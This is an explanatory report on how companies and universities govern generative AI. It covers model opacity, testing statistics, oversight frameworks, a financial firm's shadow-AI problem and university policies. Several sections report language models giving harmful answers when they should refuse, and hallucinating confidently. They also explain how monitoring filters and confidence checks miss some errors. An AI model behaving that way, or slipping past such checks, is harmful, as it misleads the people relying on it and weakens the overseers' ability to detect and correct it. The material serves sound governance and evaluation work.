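# Corporate and university AI governance: whether opaque algorithms can be kept under effective human control

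## What organisations are trying to control, and why it is hard to see into

Corporate and university AI governance is the set of rules, roles, review steps and technical controls by which an organisation decides how its people may use artificial intelligence and checks that use. Most recent effort concerns generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, code or actions from a prompt, using a model trained on large amounts of data. A law firm may use it to draft letters, a human-resources (HR) office to answer staff questions, and a university to tutor students.

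Organisations usually buy their AI systems. The provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. One organisation can be both, as when a university's IT department builds a tutoring tool on a bought-in model and puts the university's name on it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses these roles to divide legal duties.

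Older office software is easier to govern. A payroll program follows instructions that a programmer can read, and the same input gives the same payslip every time. Neither is true of generative systems, because of how they produce answers.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model, the kind of model behind most of these tools, is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function predicts text well. Nobody writes them by hand, and an engineer cannot look up the one that holds a particular rule or fact. When a user types a prompt, the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling, adds it to the text,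 and repeats the process for the next token. A page takes several hundred repetitions.

Suppose an employee asks a company's HR assistant how much notice to give before parental leave, and the correct answer is eight weeks. After the words "You must give", the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability | How the sentence goes on |
|---|---|---|
| eight | 0.900 | eight weeks' notice |
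| at | 0.080 | at least eight weeks' notice |
| 8 | 0.019 | 8 weeks' notice |
| no | 0.001 | no notice |

Ten employees who ask the question may well get correct answers that are worded differently. About one employee in a thousand will read that no notice is necessary. That answer is a hallucination, a false statement that a generative system presents as fact, and it is worded as confidently as the correct ones.

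Many systems have a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens these probabilities. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, yet identical requests often get different answers. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this happens mainly because the load on the server varies. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round at each step, the order can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. Suiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that when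 Thinking Machines sent one large model the same request 1,000 times, it got 80 different outputs, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a program that runs models on servers.

Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the additions, though this makes the system somewhat slower. It would help investigators replay incidents, since a provider may currently be unable to reproduce a strange answer that a deployer complains about. But a repeatable system would also repeat its mistakes. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports safety failures, such as a model answering when it should have refused, in about 5.5% of responses at temperature zero. Even with the order fixed, a user who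 words the question slightly differently gets a new set of probabilities.

### What a clean set of tests leaves open

Testing the assistant before staff rely on it is a sensible precaution, but a small test will probably miss a rare fault. Suppose the HR team asks it 100 questions. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong on average, the chance that all 100 answers are right is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%.

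If a system fails each test with probability *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* tests without a failure. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, solves the equation by taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test runs.

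| Tests, all passed | Chance of this if 1 answer in 1,000 is bad | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 520 | 59% | 0.58% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

The row for 520 matches the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts that Kaur (2026) uses as a worked case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur defends testing against people who think it worthless, and the defence holds for common faults, because 299 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate at the usual 95% standard. But for rare faults, a clean result does little to tell models apart. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 as one that fails once in 2,000.

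The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, conditions that office testing seldom meets. A hundred rewordings of one question by one HR officer are far from a hundred independent tests. Some employee will also type a muddled question, half of it in Polish, that nobody on the test team is likely to have tried.

Better models and bigger tests lower the upper bound on the failure rate but don't bring it to zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) lists two models that got through 100,000 tests without a failure on some types of question, when the testers took a majority vote over eight answers. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, while "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, allows only one in 100,000.

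Asking each question only once hides a further share of the risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, all with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. For the most cautious of the five, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of that rise may come from errors by the software that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged harmless answers at a rate of one in 10,000, those errors alone would make about 63% of the requests appear to have drawn a harmful answer. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, though the probability table would lead anyone to expect a rise.

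Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can give safe responses throughout a small trial and still produce dangerous ones across billions of requests. The stakes are lower for the HR assistant, but if it answers 10,000 questions a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it misinforms ten employees a month.

Testers can learn more by looking for a particular fault than by running many ordinary prompts. In a hypothetical case of Kaur's, an attack succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe model and once in ten against a safe one. A single failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that reveal no fault, if the fault occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But somebody has to suspect the fault first, which would be much easier if they could see inside the system.

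### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot tell why it produced a given output. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity that earlier discussion had often conflated. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) labels them intentional opacity (secrecy), illiterate opacity (lack of technical literacy) and intrinsic opacity (the complexity of the model itself).

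Some algorithms are opaque because vendors choose to keep information about them secret. For example, a vendor may treat the method its recruitment tool uses to rank job applicants as a trade secret, or refuse to tell a university how often its software wrongly flags honest students' essays as AI-written. A contract can reduce this secrecy considerably, because a buyer can insist on error rates, access to logs and notice of changes before it signs. How much it gets depends on its bargaining power, and a small college will get less than a bank.

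Sometimes the information is available but the people who need it cannot interpret it. An insurer's claims manager may have the full technical report on a claims assistant but not know what a false-positive rate is. An exam board may see that a detector scored an essay at 0.8 and take this for an 80% chance of cheating, which may not be what the score measures. The remedy is training, though not to an engineer's level. The exam board mostly has to learn what the score measures and how often it is misleading.

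A model's complexity can keep it opaque even when experts have full access to it. Suppose a company runs an open model on its own servers, and the model leaves a penalty clause out of a contract summary. The company's engineers can print every number that went into the summary and still be unable to explain the omission. A computer science department that uses the same model as a tutor would face the same problem if the tutor marked a student's correct proof as wrong. No contract can oblige a provider to hand over an explanation that it doesn't have. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as often difficult to predict "even for developers". Research into how models work may reduce this kind of opacity over time, but a deployer can do little to speed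 it up.

In practice the causes of opacity overlap, but it helps a buyer to distinguish them. For example, a vendor asked for error rates may reply that nobody fully understands neural networks. That is true, but it is irrelevant to whether the vendor has counted the system's errors.

### What counts as control

People can control many systems without understanding how they work inside. An accountant who checks an AI-written total against the ledger will catch a wrong figure without knowing how it arose. For an organisation, effective control means being able to detect a bad output or action, stop or change it in time, and correct its effects.

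In the case of the employee who read that parental leave needs no notice, the company could detect the error through, for example, a complaint or a regular comparison of the assistant's answers with the written policy. It can stop the error if HR can block the topic or switch the assistant off before more people rely on it. To correct the harm, it has to find everyone who got the same answer and fix their leave. A company can have some of these abilities and lack others. One that can switch the assistant off but keeps no logs will not know when to do so. If the vendor deletes logs after 30 days, a company that discovers the error in June cannot find the people it misled in March. With AI agents, which are generative systems that take actions such as sending messages or running code, a company may have only seconds to stop an error.

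*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to define human oversight. People monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe. To intervene, overseers must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to act on it. Those who are responsible but lack that power provide only an "illusion of human control". Even well-placed overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

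Philosophers have developed an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that a person "in the loop" may only be pressing a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would behave differently if they were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The HR assistant would fail in the same way if the company raised the notice period to twelve weeks and the assistant kept answering eight. Tests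 written under the old policy would not reveal the problem.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must meet both requirements. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Many software purchases fit this description, with the provider in the programmers' position and the deployer in the commanders'.

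A system can satisfy the philosophers' account but fail the detect, stop and correct test, or the reverse. An assistant might track company policy faithfully, with a well-informed manager who answers for it, even though nobody can recall a bad letter once it has been sent. An editor who checks and rewrites every draft keeps effective control over a writing tool that tracks very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons a system should track, which people in a university will disagree about. An essay detector, for example, may serve the administration's wish for speed and neglect the student's interest in a fair hearing. The practical advantage of effective control is that an organisation can rehearse it, by planting a wrong answer and timing how long its staff take to notice it, withdraw it and reach the people who saw it. Tracing is more useful for deciding who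 should run the rehearsal.

An AI governance framework does not guarantee any of these abilities. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, separates governance formalisation, the visible committees, policies and job titles, from governance control, the actual authority over how a system behaves and changes. An advisory committee without a veto is only formalisation, as are ethics principles that nobody enforces. Frimpong also argues that more governance can mean less control, though the paper is conceptual and has no data to test this. The distinction is sound, and it matters most for deployers, who remain accountable for results while the vendor decides when the model changes. An HR assistant that passed 3,000 tests in May may be running on a different model in June, so that the company's test results describe a model it no longer uses.

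## How companies approve and monitor uses of generative AI

A company can only control a use of AI that it knows about, so an approval procedure usually begins with a form. Suppose an HR team wants to buy an AI assistant that answers staff questions about leave. The table below follows the team's proposal through a large company, combining advice from three guides. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) is from COSO, which is sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Practical Manual for Establishing a Chief AI Officer and Implementing AI Governance* (2026) is mainly for private companies. The third is the generative AI profile that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024.

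| Stage | Who decides | Record left |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The head of HR, as the named owner, submits it | Intake form, entry in the company's AI inventory |
| Risk rating | The owner drafts it and the chief AI officer approves it | Rating with reasons, impact assessment |
| Pilot | The owner, once the impact assessment is complete | Test results and known limits |
| Approval to go live | The owner, the chief AI officer, the head of security and the legal team jointly, plus a company-wide committee for high-risk uses | Signed approval with any conditions |
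| Operation | The owner, with a second person's approval for changes | Logs, change history, incident reports |
| Later review | Internal audit and the committee | Audit report, revised rating |
| Retirement | The owner and the IT department | Shutdown record, archived logs |

COSO recommends that the inventory list each use's owner, objective, data sources, model name and level of criticality. NIST would add the model's version, its known faults and the people who oversee it. An HR team that records only the product's name has no record of which version it approved if the vendor later changes the underlying model. COSO also recommends asking whether the job needs generative AI at all. A searchable policy page would give every employee the same answer of eight weeks, and if the committee had HR improve that page instead of deploying the assistant, it would avoid the risk of hallucinations.

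The risk rating determines how many other people review a proposal, but the person who drafts the rating is often the one who wants the tool. NIST's list of risk factors includes harm to people's rights or safety, links to other IT systems, and worse effects on some groups than on others. An assistant that explains leave policy might rate as low or medium risk, while the same software ranking job applicants would rate as high. For uses that could seriously affect someone's life, liberty, property or basic rights, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that a person make the final decision in each case and that the chief AI officer be able to veto the launch. A start-up with a few dozen staff can manage with a simpler process. The manual suggests giving one colleague from outside the product team the power to stop a release, which costs very little and which many advisory committees cannot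 do.

NIST advises companies to set minimum performance thresholds before deciding whether to launch a system. A team that chooses its threshold after the pilot will be tempted to choose one the system has already met. If HR decides that at most one in 1,000 answers about leave may be wrong, it needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to support that limit, by the rule of three. The profile also covers developers deciding whether to release their own models, so some of its advice, such as testing whether a model would help someone make chemical weapons, matters little to an HR department.

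### Controls, logs and shutdown

Some controls apply to every answer. COSO recommends that companies block or escalate outputs when the system's confidence is low, and that whoever configures a system should not also approve its outputs. In one of its examples, an accounting agent posts a transaction only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold, and no one can change that threshold alone. The HR assistant might have to quote the current leave policy in every answer and pass questions about dismissal to a person. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds limits on retrieval, so that the assistant cannot open one employee's file to answer another's question.

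Low confidence is a good warning of some errors, but a model can also be confidently wrong. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, gives an invented example in which software asks a model the same question ten times. Grouped by meaning, seven answers agree, two others agree with each other, and one stands alone. Their entropy, a measure of disagreement, is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Full agreement would give 0 and an even three-way split 1.10, so the model may well be guessing. But if a company raised its notice period to twelve weeks and its assistant kept answering eight, all ten wrong answers would agree and the entropy would be zero.

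Software can catch that error by comparing the answer with a reference document, provided somebody has updated the document. In the invented case, the document supports three of the answer's four claims. That gives a score of 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a person. A lower threshold would let more errors through, while a higher one would send more good answers to reviewers, who may miss the errors anyway. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the threshold as a choice that the company should justify in writing.

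For systems with significant effects, COSO wants companies to log prompts, outputs, system messages, and the model's version and settings. HR can use such a log to find everyone who received a wrong answer. But the log also shows which employees have asked about parental leave, including some who haven't yet told their manager that they are expecting a child. The company therefore has to restrict who can read the log and set a deletion date late enough for HR to trace a March error in June.

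Approval at launch covers the system as it was on that day. COSO treats prompts, thresholds and source documents as settings that need the same change control as other software, including a named approver and a way to restore the previous version. In another of its illustrations, a quarterly check reveals that a vendor's update has made a tool for extracting contract clauses less accurate, and the legal team restores the old version within 24 hours. The tool could still have been misreading contracts for up to three months before the check.

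The Japan AI Safety Institute advises that when something goes wrong, companies should first limit the harm by disabling a function or the whole system, then work out how many people were affected, why it happened and whom to notify. The manual also recommends regular internal audits, for example every quarter. Some changes should trigger a new rating before the next audit. If HR lets the assistant file leave requests as well as answer questions, for example, it becomes an AI agent and the old rating no longer applies.

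When companies retire an AI system, NIST advises them to consider how long they must keep the data, whether it could leak afterwards, and which other systems depend on the retired one. NIST also lists users' emotional entanglement with the system, which is unlikely to be a concern with a leave assistant. HR should keep the assistant's logs for some time after the shutdown, since an employee may discover bad advice only when the leave is about to start.

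### What the main frameworks ask for

Companies seldom invent these steps from scratch. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations of any size and sector, divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture across the whole organisation. The other three apply to particular systems. "Map" means working out the context and who could be harmed, "measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means acting on the results. The generative AI profile sorts its suggested actions under the same headings. These include planning how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk and regularly rehearsing the response to incidents in bought-in systems. The profile is also voluntary, and NIST expects each organisation to pick the actions that suit it.

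In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and a revised version is in progress. A company that copied its list of harms from the 2023 text will have to decide whether to keep them all. The decision should be easy for an HR department, which has to obey discrimination law whatever the framework contains.

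COSO starts from financial control. Its general 2013 framework has five components: the control environment (who is responsible and what they value), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The 2026 guidance applies each of them to eight things that generative AI can do, such as extracting data, posting transactions or drafting forecasts. Its central rule is that an AI output is a claim that needs evidence. The guidance also defines when a company is relying on AI in its controls over financial reporting. If an AI system matches journal entries to invoices and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI and must keep evidence of the prompt, the settings and the model version. If the manager repeats the matching on a sample and documents the result, the company is not relying on the AI in this sense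 and may need less evidence about it. Many office uses of AI would count as reliance if the same test were applied to them.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk procedures and audits through which an organisation runs its AI work. Unlike with NIST's framework, outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard. According to CertPro's *ISO 42001 AI Management System*, a certification firm's guide, a company must decide which of a set of controls in eight areas apply to it and record each decision in a "statement of applicability". It must also correct the failures it finds, and auditors check for this when they return in the second and third years. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a companion standard for certifiers, which covers their competence and consistency. NSAI, Ireland's national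 standards body, adjusts the length of an audit to the complexity and risk of the company's AI.

A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within a stated scope. The company chooses the scope, so a certificate may cover the customer-service division and leave out HR. The certificate does not show that any particular system gives correct answers. An auditor could certify a company whose leave assistant is wrong once in 1,000 times, provided the company has a procedure for handling complaints. DQS, a certification body with a commercial interest in promoting the standard, states that the standard does not by itself confer compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns companies against presenting the certificate as a "blanket exemption". A customer will learn more about a company's control of its AI from the scope, the statement of applicability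 and the record of the last incident than from the certificate itself.

There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies published between January 2022 and March 2026 and found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. Studies measured hallucination and bias, but the governance literature had no shared measure of whether oversight worked or whether people got redress. COSO's cases are illustrations that name no company, and the new controls solve the problem in every one. A study from MIT is the best account of a real company where new controls didn't solve the problem.

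### FinCo: a thorough process that staff avoided

*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a March 2026 briefing by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, published by the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), describes a global financial services firm referred to as FinCo and draws on 2025 interviews with seventeen of its leaders. After generative AI took off in late 2022, FinCo's employees began using unapproved tools to draft client messages, summarise reports and write marketing copy. This alarmed executives, because a data breach or regulatory violation can ruin a financial firm. They responded by setting up formal governance, which the briefing groups into five domains.

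| Domain | What FinCo built | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Values such as privacy by design and no automated decision-making | Little; the researchers considered these sound |
| Policies | A company-wide AI policy, at the board's request | It took close to a year and hundreds of people, and was out of date on completion |
| People | AI Review Committees from several departments, with power to decide | Members focused on risk consistently outnumbered those who argued for new uses |
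| Processes | Regional committees met monthly on low- and medium-risk proposals, a corporate one quarterly on high-risk proposals | Low-risk proposals moved no faster than high-risk ones |
| Platforms | FinGPT, a secure internal tool for using approved models | Staff needed sign-off from both the legal team and a committee to use it |

A year later, new projects had almost stopped. One low-risk AI agent prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval. The regional committees met every month, so the meeting schedule alone cannot explain the delay. Van der Meulen and colleagues blame the number of proposals, which was more than committees with fixed meetings could handle. Outside the committees, project teams also had to meet separate criteria set by the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams.

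Frustrated staff at FinCo went back to unapproved tools, and vendors began pitching directly to managers who could not get a project through the official process. Shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval or knowledge, became more widespread than it had been before the governance existed. The board then ordered an urgent redesign.

The treatment of FinGPT particularly weakened FinCo's control. The tool logged conversations, masked personal details and blocked outgoing internet traffic. An employee who gave up waiting for access and used a public chatbot had none of these protections, and FinCo had no record of the conversation. If the chatbot invented a figure in a client letter, FinCo could learn of it only from the client and could not search for other letters with the same error. COSO recommends periodic scans and surveys to find shadow AI, but a scan of the company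 network will miss questions typed into a phone, and a survey depends on people admitting that they use it.

The study covers one firm under a pseudonym, and its leaders were recalling events whose outcome they knew. The briefing gives no count of unapproved tools before or after, so "more widely than before" rests on what the researchers heard. Chatbots also improved a great deal over the same period, so shadow use might have grown under any policy. Member organisations including PwC, Cognizant, Barclays and JPMorgan Chase fund the MIT centre, and some of them might well welcome an argument for lighter review. Still, the basic mechanism doesn't depend on evidence from FinCo, because some people with a deadline and access to a free chatbot will not wait six months.

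### The arithmetic of a review queue

A hard-working committee can still build up a queue like FinCo's. Suppose it receives 25 proposals a month and can decide 10 (both numbers are invented). The queue grows by 15 a month, so after six months 90 proposals are waiting. If the committee takes them in order, a new one will wait nine months.

| | Committee reviews everything | Low-risk proposals exempt |
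|---|---|---|
| New proposals for the committee each month | 25 | 7.5 |
| Decisions it can make each month | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting after six months | 90 | 0 |
| Wait for the next proposal | 9 months | Until the next meeting |

The right-hand column is based on the assumption that 70% of proposals are low risk and that the company has let these go ahead without committee review from the start. If a company makes this change after six months instead, and the queue has the same mix, 63 of the 90 waiting proposals can go ahead at once. The committee then has spare capacity to review 2.5 of the other 27 each month, so clearing them takes about eleven months.

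The committee could also clear the queue by spending less time on each proposal. In a two-hour monthly meeting, ten proposals get twelve minutes each, while 25 get less than five. Handling 25 looks more productive on paper, and every proposal has a signed approval, but it is less clear that anyone has read the proposals.

The company exempts low-risk proposals, so 210 uses a year will start on the basis of a form alone. If the form understates the risk of one in twenty, about ten of those uses will be riskier than anyone realises. Once the old queue is gone, the committee could use some of its spare time to check exempt uses. Two checks a month would cover 11% of them, and random selection would probably find only one of the ten. The committee would do better to look first at uses whose logs show personal data or a sudden rise in users.

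A risk rating that was correct at approval can go out of date. A note-taking tool that five people try in a pilot may have 5,000 users a year later. Low-risk uses can also fail together. If forty of them run on the same vendor's model, one bad update can affect them all, and a committee that considered each proposal separately would not have noticed this shared dependence.

### Minimum viable governance

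Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend "minimum viable governance", the least governance that manages risk effectively while leaving the organisation free to pursue opportunities. It should be "structurally agile", meaning that managers can adjust or abolish a rule or committee when conditions change. Their example is a highly regulated organisation with three risk tiers. High-risk projects go to a full committee, medium-risk projects go ahead on a platform with ready-made controls, and teams with low-risk projects use approved tools. Reviewers use a short form to sort proposals into these tiers without having to meet. The organisation also requires a later check on whether the risk has changed, and one of its leaders said, "if this initiative really grows legs, we're going to revisit it."

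They also want governance to be "trustworthy by design", with controls built into the tools people use. A healthcare organisation in their research passes every prompt and answer through a proxy, which is software placed in front of its language models. The proxy logs the prompts and answers, checks the answers for hallucinations and filters out policy violations. A committee can then see how staff use a tool and intervene, instead of having to guess in advance how they will use it. FinCo had built most of these controls into FinGPT but still required permission to use it.

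Another characteristic, "integrated end-to-end", means that legal, risk and technical staff follow one process. One financial firm put a risk officer in its data-platform teams from the first day, and its platform later passed a full audit with no findings. The last characteristic, "opportunity-sensitive", means that committees consider what the company could lose by delaying a decision. The researchers suggest tracking how long decisions take as well as the number of incidents.

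It is hard to know how little governance is enough. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that a company has too much when shadow AI and decision times grow, and too little when incidents rise or gaps appear in its audit trail. Decision times are easy to measure, but shadow AI is hard to count because people hide it. Incident counts are even less reliable, since a company that detects no incidents will report none, and the first sign of a rare but serious fault may be the harm it causes. They also cite earlier CISR work in which organisations with well-developed "minimum viable policy" made complex decisions in half the average time and spotted new opportunities at three times the rate of their peers. These figures do not measure whether the decisions were safe. They also date from January 2023, before most companies had any policy on generative AI, and good management may explain both the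 policies and the results.

The tiers still look like an improvement on FinCo's system, because they save the committee's time for the proposals that need it. They also fit a hypothesis in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) that controls should match the authority an organisation gives its AI, because too few create danger and too many create needless friction, as FinCo's two signatures did for a safe experimental tool. The hypothesis came from interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026. By contrast with FinCo, a manager in one government ministry told the researchers that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while colleagues were still writing the policies. This is one person's figure for one ministry, and the hypothesis has not yet been tested quantitatively, but the figure suggests that use can spread well before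 it is approved.

### Who depends on whom after launch

Approval committees tend to consist of the people needed before launch, such as lawyers, security staff and engineers. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for the European Conference on Information Systems (ECIS), Schmitt and Grauer (2026) studied eight organisations and identified five roles: technology owner, business owner, knowledge owner, risk and compliance, and end user. They found that the business at first depends on engineers to build the system, but the engineers later depend on the knowledge owners, the risk and compliance staff, and the users to steer it.

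In the HR example, the knowledge owner is whoever maintains the leave policy. An engineer can see that the assistant answers "eight weeks" quickly and consistently but cannot tell that the policy changed to twelve last Monday. The knowledge owner would recognize the error, as would an employee who has just read the new policy. If the knowledge owner doesn't know the assistant exists and employees have nowhere to report a bad answer, the company loses its two best ways of detecting the error, even if the committee reviewed the launch carefully.

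Schmitt and Grauer also compare three ways of coordinating the roles: an AI business unit, AI squads and an AI spine. Eight organisations are too few to show which arrangement suits most companies. Knowing about the shift in dependence is more useful, because a company can respond to it easily by giving the policy writer a place in the change process and the power to block a topic while the assistant is out of date.

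### Whether more governance can mean less control

FinCo's leaders added governance and ended up with more AI use that they could not see. Frimpong's Governance Inversion Hypothesis, published in June 2026, is a general theory of how this happens when regulatory pressure grows on organisations that rely heavily on AI. It proposes four mechanisms, which a single example can illustrate. Suppose the HR assistant starts telling employees they need not give notice before parental leave.

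Frimpong calls the first mechanism fragmentation of authority. HR owns the policy, IT runs the software, the compliance team interprets the rules and the privacy office protects the logs. Each has a say, but it is unclear who may switch the assistant off. Symbolic governance, such as an ethics committee that can only advise, makes this harder to notice because it reassures customers and regulators. Externalisation of control means HR must also wait for the vendor to repair the model. The last mechanism is authority paralysis, in which the people who could act wait for one another, partly for fear of liability, while the assistant keeps answering questions.

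Sociologists have long argued that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate and then carry on much as before. Frimpong cites Meyer and Rowan's 1977 work for this idea, known as decoupling, in which a useless committee leaves control unchanged. Frimpong also describes inversion, in which adding the committee reduces control because it scatters authority and slows people down.

That is a much stronger claim, and the paper, which is purely conceptual, does not test it. Frimpong lists signs that researchers could look for, such as overlapping committees, unclear veto powers and slow escalation, but many of these could result from an organisation's size or the difficulty of the technology rather than from its governance. The hypothesis also applies most strongly where AI is complex, vendors are powerful and internal authority is weak. If a company's control improved as its governance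 grew, a defender of the hypothesis could reply that the company's authority was already strong, so a fair test would have to measure authority first.

FinCo supports the hypothesis only in part. Its departments each applied their own criteria, which is a good example of fragmentation, and its slow approvals resemble paralysis, although Frimpong is mainly concerned with slow responses when something goes wrong. But FinCo's committees had real power over proposals, so they were not symbolic. They used that power so freely that staff went around them and turned to tools the committees had no power over.

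The organisations with built-in controls are evidence against the simple version of the theory, that governance reduces control merely by growing. The healthcare organisation's proxy gave it a record of every interaction and a way to filter bad answers, according to van der Meulen and colleagues. The financial firm added a risk officer, who gave the platform team a direct link to legal and audit staff. In neither case did the extra governance compete for a committee's time or leave people unsure who could act. The evidence is thin, since the briefing reports no error rates for the proxy, and an audit without findings shows mainly that the platform met the auditors' criteria. A filter also stops only the faults that somebody has thought to look for. Even so, the effect of additional governance probably depends on whether it gives a particular person the means to see or stop something.

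Frimpong does not argue against regulation. The paper advises giving one body a clear veto, direct access to technical information and the power to pause a system, which is compatible with these cases. Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, reports that 25% of organisations say they have a fully implemented AI governance programme, but that figure doesn't show how many have given a body these powers. Committee minutes are more informative because they show how often members refused a proposal, attached a condition or withdrew an earlier approval. A committee that has never done any of these may be symbolic, or its decisions may be so predictable that teams fix their proposals before submitting them. In the second case, the teams should be able to say what they changed.

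## How universities govern generative AI

A company can choose which AI tools its staff may use and discipline anyone who uses others. A university has that kind of power over only part of its campus. Central administrators run payroll, admissions and IT much as a company would, but professors traditionally decide what to teach and how to mark it, and researchers also answer to funders and journals. Most people on campus are students, not employees. The university cannot vet the apps on their phones, and if it suspects a student of cheating with one, it needs evidence and must hold a fair hearing, because the student could lose a degree.

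Public universities also answer to the state. The University System of Georgia's *New Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires every institution in the system to adopt policies or procedures for using AI in academic work. Kennesaw State University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires a central committee to approve uses of AI in teaching, research and administration before they begin. Read literally, this rule covers a lecturer who wants to try a chatbot in one seminar, and a committee that enforced it would soon have a queue like FinCo's. The Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), by contrast, leaves most academic decisions to academics.

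### Who decides at Georgia Tech

The table below combines Georgia Tech's two policies, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Academic and Research Contexts Policy* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Administrative and Employment Contexts Policy* (2026). A steering committee approved both in June 2026, about eight months after the academic draft of 14 October 2025, but the posted texts still have no effective date. Georgia Tech has also published interim versions.

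| Decision | Who makes it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether students may use AI on an assignment | The instructor | Honor code, college rules |
| How a research team uses AI | The lead researcher | Funders' and publishers' rules |
| Which tools staff and researchers may use | A local AI contact for one unit, or the AI Governance Committee for the whole institute | A central approval standard |
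| Whether to buy a tool | No one alone; the tool must be on an approved register first | Risk assessment, contract terms |
| Whether to suspend a harmful tool | The chief information officer or chief information security officer | Investigation before the tool returns |
| Whether a student uses a personal AI tool with their own data | The student | Course rules |

Georgia Tech's policies put a firmer duty to verify AI output on administrators than on instructors. Administrators "must" verify output before relying on it, and may not use it for official work if no reliable source can confirm it, while instructors "should" verify output before it informs a grade. The weaker wording matters to students, who could receive a wrong grade if an instructor doesn't check. The likely reason for it is academic freedom, since a binding rule about marking would require someone to check how professors mark.

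Georgia Tech did tighten a different rule. Its interim academic policy stated that instructors and researchers "should" use approved tools, and Georgia Tech changed this to "must" in the June text.

Georgia Tech's administrative policy also lets either of two named officers order everyone to stop using a tool once somebody has confirmed that it is causing harm. Units that rely on AI for critical work must know how to do that work without it. The interim academic policy has no equivalent clause.

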